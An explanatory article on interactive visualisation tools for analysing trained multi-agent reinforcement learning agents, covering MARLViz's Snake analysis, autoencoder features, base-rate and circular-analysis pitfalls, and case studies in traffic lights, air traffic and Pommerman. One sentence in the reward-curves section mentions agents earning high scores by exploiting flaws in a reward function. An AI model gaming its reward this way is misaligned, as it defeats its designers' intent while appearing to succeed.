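# Interactive visualisation of how multi-agent reinforcement learning agents behave in different environment settings

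## Agents, environment settings and interactive charts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers apply it where many decisions interact, such as controlling traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or playing team video games. They choose the environment and the rewards but don't specify the programs' behaviour, so after training they have to find out what the programs have learned to do. Since about 2018, a small body of research has produced interactive visualisation tools for this purpose. A typical tool shows several connected charts on one screen, drawn from recordings of many trained programs. Analysts use the charts to find programs that behave alike and to see which training conditions they came from.

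### A game with three robots

The University of Edinburgh's 2025 lectures on multi-agent reinforcement learning use a small game called level-based foraging, in which three robots of differing skill have to collect all the apples in a field. Every robot and every apple has a level. Robots next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's level, so a low-level robot can collect low-level apples alone but needs help with higher-level ones.

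Each robot is an agent, meaning a program that observes an environment, acts in it and receives rewards. At every time step the environment has a state, here the positions of the robots and the remaining apples. A robot may see only part of the state, and that part is its observation. The robot then moves, lifts or waits, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns events into these numbers. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a navigation task based on the video game Doom in which the agent received 0.5 for each item it gathered in the right order, −0.25 for failing, and −0.0001 for every step, which slightly penalised taking longer.

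A policy is the learned rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, write it as π: O → A, a function from observations to actions; some policies give each action a probability instead. Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones. Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after each step:

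Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot's estimate for lifting is 0.4, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 1.0. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 0.46. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and people can no longer read the policy directly from the program.

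An episode is one run of the environment from start to end. In this game, it ends when the last apple is gone or time is up. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A training run contains thousands of episodes, and chance affects many parts of it, such as the starting positions, the initial numbers in the network and the actions an agent tries at random. The seed is the number that fixes all this randomness. Because two seeds can lead to different policies, researchers repeat their runs. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, used five independent runs for each experiment.

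An environment setting consists of the values researchers choose for one run, such as the game mode, the number of agents and the reward function. A scenario is one group of agents trained and recorded together under one setting.

### Learning among other learners

Two level-1 robots must work together to lift a level-2 apple. In this example, each robot that helps lift it receives a reward of 1, and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.3. If robot B joins in with probability p, robot A's expected reward is p − 0.3 for trying and 0 for waiting. Early in training, B mostly wanders and p is 0.1, so trying is worth −0.2 and A does better to wait. Later, p rises to 0.9 and trying is worth 0.6, so A does better to try, even though the field and A's observation are the same. The same calculation applies to B, using the probability that A joins in. The pair can therefore settle into always lifting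 together or never trying, and under the same setting, the seed may decide which.

Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes changes caused by other agents' learning from changes in the environment itself, which can also affect a single learner. In the notation of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agent i's expected return Jⁱ depends on both its own policy πⁱ and the other agents' policies π⁻ⁱ. Jⁱ can therefore change even when the environment and πⁱ stay the same, so the convergence guarantees of ordinary single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

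One common remedy is to give each agent extra information during training only. Each traffic-light agent studied in *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had an actor network, which chose actions from local observations, and a critic network, which evaluated those actions using the states and actions of all the agents. This makes learning more stable, but an agent's behaviour still depends on the agents around it, so a chart that labels a robot "cautious" describes how it behaved with particular partners.

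### The setting in training and the setting on view

Agents can be recorded under different conditions from those they learned in. In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) took a policy that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre. They kept the policy fixed and ran it in simulation hundreds of times, varying settings such as the friction of the surface and the ball's starting place.

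Opponents can differ too. In Pommerman, teams of two try to eliminate each other with bombs. For *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors*, Agarwal, Latif and colleagues (2022) trained a team by self-play, against copies of itself, and then recorded it playing a different team, which used tree search and had won a 2018 competition. Their charts show how the learners fared against that opponent, and another one might have drawn out other habits. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, collect their data throughout training and have no separate test phase, so many of their records come from policies that were still changing.

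Jaunet and colleagues explain that their agent does not always take the action it rates highest during training, because it has to explore, but always does so once trained. An odd movement in a training record may therefore just be exploration. An analyst also can't fix the test cases as one would for an image classifier because, as Metz and colleagues point out, the analyst controls only the starting states, and the policy helps to determine every state after that.

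### What reward curves and replays leave out

The usual summary of a training run is a reward curve, which plots the total reward per episode against training time. Agents that behave quite differently can produce the same curve. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both always choose rock draw every round and average zero. Two players who choose at random also average zero in the long run, but only they are at an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports agents whose reward matched the expected value although a better opponent could have exploited them, and agents with near-optimal policies whose rewards had not settled.

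Scores are even less reliable for comparing agents across environment settings. A team that loses three robots scores −3 if the penalty for each loss is 1 point and −30 if it is 10, even if the team plays identically. Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) make this point about reward functions in general in *ReLVis*. They add that an agent can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without learning what its designers wanted.

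When Metz and colleagues interviewed reinforcement learning experts, they found that studying agents' behaviour often came down to watching videos, which is slow. For a single walking-robot task, Saldanha and colleagues logged 15 training runs with almost 16,000 episodes and 3.8 million observations, which would take about 21 hours to replay at 50 observations a second. Videos of several agents are also harder to follow. In *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents*, Lee, Rhee and Shin (2024) explain that they built their tool, MARLViz, partly because all the agents move at once, and a viewer struggles to follow any one of them or to see its effect on the rest.

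### Linked charts and their history

Visual analytics joins automatic analysis to interactive charts, so that a person can steer the inquiry. Conventionally, as *Agentic Dashboards* (2026) describes it, designers choose the analytical methods and build the charts beforehand, for known data and known goals, and experts in the subject then work within the finished application. (The paper's own proposal is to let an AI assistant choose methods and charts during the analysis, within limits that the designers set.)

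Linked views are charts that draw on the same records and update together. In the basic operation, called brushing and linking, the analyst selects points in one chart and the other charts redraw to show only the selected data. For example, a scatter plot might show sixty apple-picking teams as points, half of them trained with a penalty for wasted time, with teams that played alike close together. The analyst drags a rectangle around twenty points, and a bar chart beside the plot now counts only those twenty teams, of which sixteen had the penalty. That is 80 per cent, and the analyst needs to compare it with the 50 per cent among all teams to see that the penalty is more common in the selection. Clicking a point might then open that team's paths, its rewards over time and its replay.

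The early tools dealt with single agents. Wang, Gou and colleagues, in *DQNViz*, worked on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. They wrote the agent's play as a string of symbols, one per action, and searched it for patterns much as one searches a text. The search turned up loops in which the paddle went back and forth to no purpose until a random action broke the loop. It also turned up random actions that spoiled an intentional move and cost a life. They then used a pattern detector to control the random actions, and compared this with fixed rates of random action over 25,000 game steps, averaging ten runs:

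| Rule for random actions | Random steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 5% | 1,269 | 4,199 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 492 | 3,781 |
| Pattern detector | 503 | 4,899 |

The 2 per cent rule used about as many random actions as the detector but scored lowest, so the detector's gain seems to have come from the timing of its random actions.

ReLVis (2019) moved to tasks with continuous movement and drew each episode as a "squiggle", a thumbnail of its path through the observations. DRLViz displayed an agent's memory, 128 numbers at each time step, as a heat map beside the agent's observations and actions. VISITOR (2023) was designed for arbitrary environments and for comparing policies. According to its paper, most earlier tools needed a particular kind of network or suited only one use. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies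 the idea to training, with people comparing whole groups of behaviours to give an agent feedback.

Tools for several agents began around 2020 with *Bombalytics* (2020), which gives an overview of many Pommerman games. Later systems cover air traffic management, agents that communicate in a simple two-dimensional world, and traffic lights. The software company Kitware now offers *MIXTAPE* for tasks such as wargaming. The field is still small. Of more than 250 works on explaining reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 10 that explain policies by visual analysis, fewer than for any other way of explaining policies. The count is somewhat low because it stops at 2024 and omits ReLVis and VISITOR.

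### Four claims a chart might support

The most modest claim is about what the agents did. Saldanha and colleagues trained agents to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. By comparing squiggles and then watching videos, they identified three successful strategies: one swing, two swings, or just keeping the pendulum balanced when it started at the top. The recordings are the evidence for this, though the choice of episodes or the judgement of which ones are alike could be wrong.

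A second kind of claim links a behaviour to a setting. Lee and colleagues selected a group of similar agents in MARLViz, saw that most came from certain settings, and concluded that settings and behaviour "strongly correlate". Supporting such a claim requires many scenarios, a comparison with agents outside the group, and preferably several seeds for each setting, because agents from one training run are not independent.

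Saying that a setting caused a behaviour means that the behaviour would change if someone changed only that setting. A correlation alone does not show this. Agarwal and colleagues found that their Pommerman team idled less at the stages of training when it laid more bombs (r = −0.812), and suggested that a developer might therefore need to reward only one of the two behaviours. But they measured this over twelve stages of one training run, and both behaviours could have changed with something else the team was learning. A direct test would be to retrain the team with the changed reward, over several seeds, and count the idling again. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they changed the rule for random actions and measured the score.

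The last claim is a prediction that the agents will behave the same way in a setting where nobody has yet watched them. The maze policy of He and colleagues shows how uncertain such a prediction can be. It was trained in simulation, where the designers set the friction, for use on a real robot arm with unknown friction. The part of the network that carries information from one moment to the next was sensitive to the difference, and the policy needed further training on the real maze. Testing many simulated frictions reduces the uncertainty, but the real maze may differ in ways that no simulated setting covers. Saldanha and colleagues built ReLVis to help people see what had happened in training and find patterns in it, but left predictions about new conditions "entirely to the judgment of the RL practitioner".

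## From recorded play to a map of behaviour

MARLViz covers every step from recorded play to a claim about environment settings, which makes it a good example to examine in detail. Lee and colleagues presented it as a poster at the PacificVis visualisation conference in 2024 and put the paper online in December 2025. They demonstrated it on 216 agents playing a version of the video game Snake in 72 scenarios, an average of three agents per scenario.

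### Recording the snakes

The poster doesn't name the software that ran its game, but a public version, kc-ml2's *Marlenv*, shows how such a game works. Several snakes move around a grid, 20 cells by 20 in the standard example, and look for fruit. A snake grows by one cell when it eats. It dies when its head hits a wall or another snake's body. If it hits a body, the other snake earns a reward for the kill. If two snakes collide head to head, both die and neither earns that reward. The last snake alive earns a reward for every further step it survives.

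Marlenv's reward function has five numbers, one each for eating a fruit, killing, dying, surviving a step and being the last one left. Researchers can make any of them positive, negative or zero. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Snake Environment*, a single-player version of the same game, gives two sample reward functions. One encourages survival, with 1 point for a fruit, −10 for dying and 0.01 for each step. The other encourages fast collection, with 10 points for a fruit, −1 for dying and −0.01 for each step. In the default mode, the snake can go straight, turn left or turn right.

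An agent's record lists its action at each step and the events that brought it a reward or penalty. One snake may last 400 steps and another 30, but a simple autoencoder, which MARLViz uses next, needs lists of equal length, so someone has to decide how to summarise the steps. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested two ways of doing this on the records of language-model agents. One averaged all the steps, which discards their order. The other replaced each step with the label of a group of similar steps and kept the sequence. When they used the results to predict whether an agent had succeeded at its task, a method that used the order did best in only one of nine comparisons.

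The order of actions may matter more for a snake. A snake that turns left four times in a row moves in a tight circle, but one that spreads those turns over 76 steps can go all the way around the edge of a 20-by-20 grid. The number of left turns alone doesn't distinguish these paths, so the record must also include the number of straight moves or the snake's positions.

### Compressing the records

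An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. As Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, sets it out, an encoder g turns a record x of n numbers into a shorter code h = g(x), and a decoder f tries to rebuild the record from the code alone, giving x̃ = f(h). Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared error:

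L = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ|²

M is the number of records, and |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ|² is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The middle layer is narrower than the input, so the network can't just copy everything and has to learn regularities, for example that snakes which seldom turn also tend to die early. Training requires no labelled behaviour. Afterwards, the code h serves as the agent's feature vector, the list of numbers that summarises its behaviour.

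Michelucci shows how the size of the narrow layer affects copies of handwritten digits, using images of 784 pixels each. With a code of 16 numbers, the network rebuilt digits that a person could almost always read, and with 64 the copies were much better. With only 8, it rebuilt a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. In an analysis of snakes, the same kind of error would merge two ways of playing, and the chart would not show that this had happened.

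The loss also depends on the units of the record. Suppose the decoder gets a snake's share of left turns wrong by 0.3 and its total reward wrong by 3 points. The squared errors are 0.09 and 9, so the reward error adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Unless the columns are rescaled first, the code will mostly describe rewards. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by applying quantile normalisation to the recorded states and actions before encoding them, replacing raw values with their position in the overall distribution.

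Even a well-scaled autoencoder learns to keep whatever varies most, which may not be what an analyst cares about. *TaskSense* (2026) points out that a decision based on an image usually depends on a small part of it, but a reconstruction loss rewards the network for preserving the whole image. In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026), a standard variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the code, produced a map on which policies with high and low returns were mixed together.

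Rare behaviours are especially likely to disappear, because they contribute little to a loss averaged over all records. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, found this with policies for driving an underpowered car up a hill. They compressed each policy into a few numbers, rebuilt it, and compared its performance with the original's. In one configuration, with 50,000 generated policies and three numbers per policy, the rebuilt policies matched the originals on the standard task (a ratio of 1.02), but the ratio was only 0.47 on a task that rewarded height. They attributed this failure to the data containing few policies that were good at gaining height. If five of the 216 snakes had learned to trap their opponents, an autoencoder could represent those five badly and still achieve a low loss.

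Another difficulty with records of states and actions is that two agents can pass through similar states under quite different policies. Hu, Wang and Du (2025) warn in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clusters of such records often reflect the environment or the task instead of the policy. For example, snakes on a map with a wall across the middle will take similar paths whatever they have learned. Hu and colleagues' autoencoder gives the decoder an observation along with the code, so the code doesn't need to store what the agent saw and has more room for how the agent responded.

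Lee and colleagues report no check of their autoencoder. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) checked their encoder by comparing its learned features with a handmade summary of behaviour. They used a small grid game in which a submarine looks for treasure, simple enough to summarise behaviour by the number of right moves minus left moves and the number of moves down. The learned features separated the left-going policies from the right-going ones just as the handmade summary did. The researchers also trained the encoder with five different seeds. On a second map, where neighbouring policies should all have been equally far apart, the learned distances ranged from about 0.2 to 0.55, so the encoder alone can produce gaps of that size. For the snakes, a handmade summary might contain the share of turns, the fruits eaten per hundred steps and the number of different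 cells visited.

### From the map to a single game

MARLViz next projects the feature vectors onto a two-dimensional scatter plot, with one point per agent. The projection can distort the distances between vectors. Agents whose points lie close together form a candidate behaviour cluster. The analyst brushes the cluster, checks its agents' environment settings, and compares their actions and rewards with those of other agents, for example the share of moves that were left turns or the share of the reward that came from fruit.

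From there the analyst can open a scenario to see how its agents played. A path heatmap colours each cell of the grid by how often an agent visited it. This shows whether a snake kept to the edges or covered the whole field, but not when it was in each cell, so two snakes with overlapping heatmaps may never have met. The reward timeline shows when kills and deaths happened. Under Marlenv's rules, a kill reward for one snake at the same step as another's death means the second ran into the first. Two deaths at one step with no kill reward suggest a head-on collision. The analyst needs the replay to see whether the survivor set a trap or the other snake blundered.

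Using these steps, Lee and colleagues found clusters that came mostly from particular settings. They also described two opposed patterns, in which groups of agents differed in both how they moved and how they earned rewards. The charts support this as a description of the recorded agents, but the poster gives no measure of association to support its claim of a strong correlation between settings and behaviour.

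Lee and colleagues also don't report how many seeds they used per setting, so an unusual group of snakes may behave that way because of chance in a single training run. They didn't run a user study, so the demonstration shows only what the tool's builders could find with it.

### Comparing a cluster with its base rate

In an invented example, an analyst brushes a cluster of 30 of the 216 agents and sees that 24 of them, or 80 per cent, trained with a penalty for each step. Of all 216 agents, 72 trained with the penalty, or 33 per cent, so such agents are 2.4 times as common in the cluster as in the full set.

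| | Step penalty | No step penalty | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushed agents | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other agents | 48 | 138 | 186 |
| All agents | 72 | 144 | 216 |

If 170 of the 216 agents had trained with the penalty, the base rate would have been 79 per cent, and 24 out of 30 would have been about what a random selection would give. The bar chart for the brushed agents would have looked the same.

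The table's columns show that only 24 of the 72 agents with the penalty are in the cluster. So although most agents in the cluster had the penalty, it would be wrong to say that the penalty generally leads to this behaviour, because two-thirds of the agents with it behave in some other way. Whether the penalty causes the behaviour in the remaining third is a separate question.

A single measure can take the whole table into account. Hu and colleagues use normalised mutual information to compare clusters with the policies that produced them, and the same formula works for clusters and settings:

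NMI(C, L) = 2 I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L))

C is the cluster an agent belongs to and L is its setting. H measures the uncertainty about each of them, and I measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For the invented table it is about 0.14. It could not have reached 1, since the cluster has 30 agents and the setting has 72, but it is still much lower than "80 per cent" suggests. An analyst would do best to report the table along with the measure.

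Software can help by showing the base rate automatically. When a user brushes some points in *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool for comparing explanations of machine-learning models, it shows the distribution of each attribute for those points and for the entire dataset. It lists the attributes with the largest differences first.

Sorting the attributes can mislead, because the one at the top is selected from many, partly by chance. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) report in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that testing all the effects and interactions in a design with three factors of two, three and three levels gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one false positive, even when no effect exists. Game mode, number of agents and reward function could easily form such a design. An ordinary significance test on the table would also treat the 216 agents as independent observations,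 though agents from the same scenario trained together.

### Links built in by the features

An association can pass all these comparisons and still say little about behaviour. Take one invented episode, in which a snake eats five fruits, survives 400 steps and then dies, and score it under Hugging Face's two sample reward functions:

| Event | Survival rewards | Fast-collection rewards |
|---|---|---|
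| Five fruits | +5 | +50 |
| 400 steps survived | +4 | −4 |
| One death | −10 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | +45 |

The play is the same in both columns, but if the records contain these reward amounts, the autoencoder receives two very different inputs and will probably put them far apart. An analyst who brushes one of the two resulting clusters will find that every agent in it had the same reward function, but this link comes entirely from how the records were scored.

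The chart of reward shares has the same weakness. Fruit accounts for 56 per cent of the points gained under the survival rewards (5 of 9) and all of those gained under the fast-collection rewards. Recording only whether a reward occurred, without its size, doesn't fully solve the problem, because surviving a step counts as an event only if it earns a reward.

Makin and Orban de Xivry classify this as circular analysis. One form of it is to make two variables dependent on each other and then report that they are correlated. Their example is a correlation between a nerve cell's response after a treatment and the change in its response, which is calculated partly from the response after treatment. In the snake game, the reward function helps determine the reward records, which help determine the feature vector, and the analyst then finds that feature vectors are correlated with reward functions.

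In the two opposed patterns in MARLViz, the contrast in movement is better evidence than the contrast in rewards that the agents played differently. If the features or the charts contain reward amounts, part of the contrast in rewards could come from differences in scoring. Changing the reward function can change which turns an agent learns to make, but it doesn't change how a left turn is recorded.

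Testing the movement contrast for significance raises a different problem. The autoencoder grouped the agents partly by their actions, so the groups will differ in their actions even if all the variation is noise. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, show that ordinary p-values are invalid when researchers find clusters and test them on the same data. They derive corrected p-values, but these require an encoder trained on independent data, which rules out an autoencoder trained on the 216 agents under study. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that selecting data is harmless when the selection is independent of the result under the null hypothesis. A test of settings can meet this condition because the settings are not among the autoencoder's inputs. It does not meet it if reward amounts bring the settings in indirectly, or if the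 analyst colours the points by setting and then draws the rectangle to fit.

### Checks that would separate behaviour from scoring

The simplest check is to leave the rewards out. Mone and colleagues build their features from states and actions only, and *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* clusters behaviour before considering rewards. In the invented example, the analyst would retrain the autoencoder on actions and positions and look for the cluster again. If about 80 per cent of its agents still had the step penalty, the link between the cluster and the penalty would not depend on the reward records. If the figure fell to around 33 per cent, the link probably came from those records.

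States and actions can reveal a setting too. A snake on a small grid can't visit distant cells, and a snake with one opponent can't kill three. An analyst can remove these traces by describing positions relative to the size of the grid, or by comparing only agents that played on the same grid with the same number of opponents. In Gill and colleagues' medical tasks, a language-model agent could often reach the graded diagnosis from prior knowledge, so a classifier could separate successes from failures without using the trajectory. To remove this shortcut, they kept only the tasks on which agents succeeded less often without their tools.

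Rescoring tests the original features directly. The analyst computes the rewards of a set of recorded episodes under every reward function and passes all the versions through the encoder. Since the versions of an episode describe identical play, they should map to the same point. The distance between them shows how far the scoring alone can move a point, and the analyst can compare it with the distance between the clusters.

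Snakes that act at random provide another test, and Hugging Face's documentation includes a short program for running one. A random snake learns nothing, so the reward function can't affect what it does. The analyst would record random snakes under all the settings and process them exactly like the trained ones. If the random snakes' points also separate by reward function, the features are responsible. If only the trained snakes' points separate, the difference must come from training.

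The cluster may still be peculiar to these 216 agents. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend choosing the groups on one set of data and testing them on another. Mizui and colleagues object that clusters found in one half of a dataset have no obvious counterpart in the other half. An analyst using MARLViz can avoid this problem by keeping the trained encoder and the cluster's boundary fixed, training agents in new scenarios with new seeds, and counting the settings of the new agents that fall inside the boundary. The analyst should set aside whole scenarios for this test, because an agent's teammates and opponents shaped its play, and separating them would leak information between the two sets.

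## Case studies of trained teams in traffic, games and simulated combat

The MARLViz demonstration compared 216 agents from 72 scenarios. More often, an analyst uses a visualisation tool to examine a single trained team closely until they find something unusual. Much of the published evidence for these tools consists of such case studies.

### Four traffic lights

Zhang and colleagues built MARLens for researchers who train traffic lights. They demonstrated it on two west–east roads crossing two north–south roads, with an agent at each of the four junctions (A0, A1, B0 and B1). Cars only drive straight on. Every ten seconds, an agent gives the green light to either west–east or north–south traffic. If it switches, all its lights stay red for the first three seconds so that the junction can clear. The reward for junction i is

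Rewardᵢ = −(Queueᵢ + 2δᵢ)

Queueᵢ is the total queue on the roads leading into the junction, and δᵢ is 1 if the agent has just switched and 0 otherwise. A switch therefore costs as much as two queuing cars. An episode lasts 1,600 simulated seconds, divided into four stages of 400 seconds each:

| Stage | West–east vehicles per hour | North–south vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0 |
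| 2 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,800 |

MARLens ranks the roughly 50 training episodes by speed loss, queue length, reward and average time. For a chosen episode, it plots the traffic at each time step as a point in a projection. When the analyst circles some of the points, a road map shows how likely each junction was to give each direction a green light at those steps. Coloured bands show the lights over time, and a replay shows the cars. Other charts use attribution and decision trees to relate an agent's choices to the traffic.

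In the first case study, a professor who designs reinforcement learning models compared the first episode with the last. The projection showed four clusters, one for each stage. The clusters were less informative about the agents than the traffic lights were, because the researchers had scheduled four kinds of traffic and would probably have seen four clusters under any policy. In the first stage, when all the cars travel west–east, the untrained agents were about equally likely to give either direction a green light. By the last episode, they let only west–east traffic through in that stage. In the fourth stage, agent A1 had learned to keep north–south traffic moving until a queue built up on the other road.

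The professor compared the same junctions under the same traffic, so this is good evidence that training changed the agents' behaviour. It is less clear whether the agents learned anything better than a simple rule. In the second case study, another expert said the result looked like priority control, an existing scheme that keeps the main road green until too many vehicles are waiting on the side road. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the trained agents with such a scheme.

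MARLens collects data while the agents train. A test episode follows each training episode to check for overfitting, where agents learn the peculiarities of the training data instead of a general skill. However, the test traffic is identical to the training traffic, so agents that could cope only with these four stages would do as well on the test as agents that could handle any traffic.

### The episode with the lowest speed loss

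In the third case study, a specialist in multi-agent control noticed episode 17 in the ranking because it had the lowest speed loss of the whole training run but not the best reward. The road map and the coloured bands showed that A1 and B1, neighbours on the same west–east road, had kept that road green for the entire episode. As a result, north–south traffic jammed, and some cars got stuck inside the junctions, where they blocked west–east traffic as well. The rewards of all the agents except A0 fell rapidly during the episode.

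The jam affected a large part of the traffic, since the schedule sends as many cars north–south as west–east over a whole episode. The specialist's explanation for the low speed loss was that most west–east cars lost no speed at most time steps, which brought the average down. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stationary cars should have pushed the average up. Zhang and colleagues don't define speed loss, and the result may depend on how the simulator averages it. In this invented example, a speed loss of 0 means full speed and 1 means a standstill:

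| Lights | West–east road | North–south road | Average over roads | Average over cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction always green | 10 cars, loss 0 | 40 cars, loss 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 25 cars, loss 0.6 | 25 cars, loss 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The one-sided lights look better than the alternating ones if the simulator averages over roads, and worse if it averages over cars.

Episode 17 came about a third of the way through training, and the agents had abandoned this strategy by the end. Even so, anyone choosing a model by speed loss alone would have picked the policy from that episode. Choosing by reward would have avoided this mistake. The problem was therefore hidden only in the speed loss, although the case is sometimes described as one where the metrics in general concealed it. The specialist noticed that the two metrics conflicted, and MARLens helped him find out why.

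He found a second anomaly in a test episode. During a stage with only north–south traffic, a few cars left over from an earlier stage were stuck on the west–east road at B1. The reward function may have contributed, because it depends on queue length at each step, so one car waiting for 300 seconds adds the same penalty as 30 cars waiting for 10 seconds each. The specialist suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a light can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues don't report trying either change.

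The decision trees in MARLens suggested a more specific cause, because the trees for B1 did not use any information about the road where the cars were stuck. But these trees are separate models trained to imitate the agents' neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their outputs match. B1's network may have used information about that road that the trees left out.

### Delays for thousands of flights

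Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, did measure how well their trees imitated the network. In their system, each agent is a flight, and more than 6,500 flights cross Spanish airspace in a day. The airspace consists of sectors with limited capacity, and a hotspot occurs when too many flights are due in a sector in the same period. At each step of the simulation, an agent can add between 0 and 10 minutes to its flight's delay on the ground. The researchers averaged their results over ten independently trained models, each tested 100 times. Here are the results for three busy days in July 2019, beside those of the delays that air traffic managers actually imposed:

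| Day | Hotspots at the start | Left by actual delays | Left by agents | Actual delay per flight (minutes) | Agents' delay per flight (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 99 | 38.4 | 3.29 | 13.04 |
| 8 July | 79 | 81 | 4.6 | 2.93 | 11.40 |
| 14 July | 92 | 74 | 4.8 | 2.70 | 10.72 |

The agents removed far more hotspots but imposed about four times as much delay per flight. Kravaris and colleagues caution that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

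To explain the decisions, they trained one tree for each possible delay to predict the value the network would give that delay. The path through a tree becomes a list of reasons, such as the number of hotspots on the route and the delay the flight already has. If an agent adds one minute, the one-minute tree gives reasons for the decision and the zero-minute tree gives reasons against it. For models trained on single days, the trees' predictions agreed with the network's between 89.5 and 97.6 per cent of the time.

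Even this level of agreement leaves room for error when one flight involves many decisions. Flight IBE3340 was delayed by a total of 100 minutes through 23 separate changes. If each explanation had a 95 per cent chance of matching the network, independently of the others, the chance that all 23 matched would be about 31 per cent.

Analysts can explore the results at two levels. The *Solution Explorer* is a table of sectors and hours, with a bar in each cell for the number of flights entering and a red line where demand exceeds capacity by more than 10 per cent. The *Sector Explorer* shows individual flights and the reasons for their delays. In simulated exercises, experienced operators consulted the detailed explanations less than they had while learning to use the system, but returned to them for complex solutions. For example, they might need to find out why a flight that was in no hotspot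 at the start had been given a delay, which could happen because delays to other flights had created new hotspots on its route.

Kravaris and colleagues also tested their agents on a day they had not trained on. A model trained on five other days left 23.7 of the 92 hotspots on 14 July unresolved, a kind of result that MARLens's test could not provide. After 500 more training episodes on that day, it left 5.0, close to the 4.8 left by the models trained for that day. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) continues the research on explaining such systems.

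MADDPGViz (2023) displays the training of agents that communicate in a simple two-dimensional world. It is named after MADDPG, the training algorithm that MARLens's traffic lights also use. Zhang and colleagues criticise both MADDPGViz and the air traffic work for presenting training data without analysing how the agents reach their decisions. This seems unfair to the air traffic work, which uses trees to analyse those decisions.

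### Counting behaviours in Pommerman

The bomb-laying game Pommerman is played on an 11-by-11 grid. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent lays it, or immediately if another explosion reaches it. Agarwal, Wallner and Beck made Bombalytics (2020) to show how players compete and collaborate in the game, where the order of events matters a lot. Suppose an agent lays a bomb at step 40 and its teammate lays another beside it at step 45. The first bomb explodes at step 50 and sets off the second, which kills an opponent who would otherwise have had five more steps to escape. The match totals show two bombs and one kill. A timeline shows that the kill depended on both teammates, but not whether they had learned to do this or were lucky.

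Bombalytics covers only fully trained agents. For their later study of a team in training, Agarwal and colleagues used 13 behaviours, such as picking up a power-up that an opponent had uncovered. A group of students had defined the behaviours and written scripts to count them. After every 1,000 training epochs, up to 12,000, the researchers recorded 50 matches against the stronger tree-search team, 600 in all. They totalled each behaviour over each set of 50 matches, so their charts have 12 points per behaviour.

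An overview chart compares the two teams on all 13 behaviours, small line charts follow each behaviour through training, and a grid of scatter plots shows which behaviours and results went together. The charts show two patterns that a reward curve would not. The learning team had almost three times as many idle spells as its opponents, and these became less frequent until epoch 7,000, then more frequent again. The team also killed itself often throughout training, with signs of improvement only near the end.

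A caption to the line charts shows a behaviour that is highly correlated with the one the user has selected, and this is where the correlation of −0.812 between idling and laying bombs appears. With 13 behaviours and three match results (wins, losses and ties), there are 120 pairs to compare. If none of them were related, about six would still pass a 5 per cent significance test, which for 12 points requires a correlation beyond about ±0.58. The correlation between idling and laying bombs is well past that threshold, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.95 to −0.45. This interval also treats successive stages of one training run as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

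Another difficulty with Agarwal and colleagues' idea of rewarding or penalising only one of two correlated behaviours is that the effect may depend on which one is chosen, even though correlation is symmetric. A reward for laying bombs would probably reduce idling, because an agent has to move away from a bomb before it explodes. However, a penalty for idling might not lead to more bombs, because an agent could avoid the penalty by walking back and forth.

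Correlations with winning can also mislead. The team won less often at stages when it kicked more enemy bombs, and the poster lists these kicks as a potentially disadvantageous behaviour. But a losing team may have more enemy bombs near it to kick. If so, penalising the kicks would teach the agents to leave those bombs where they are.

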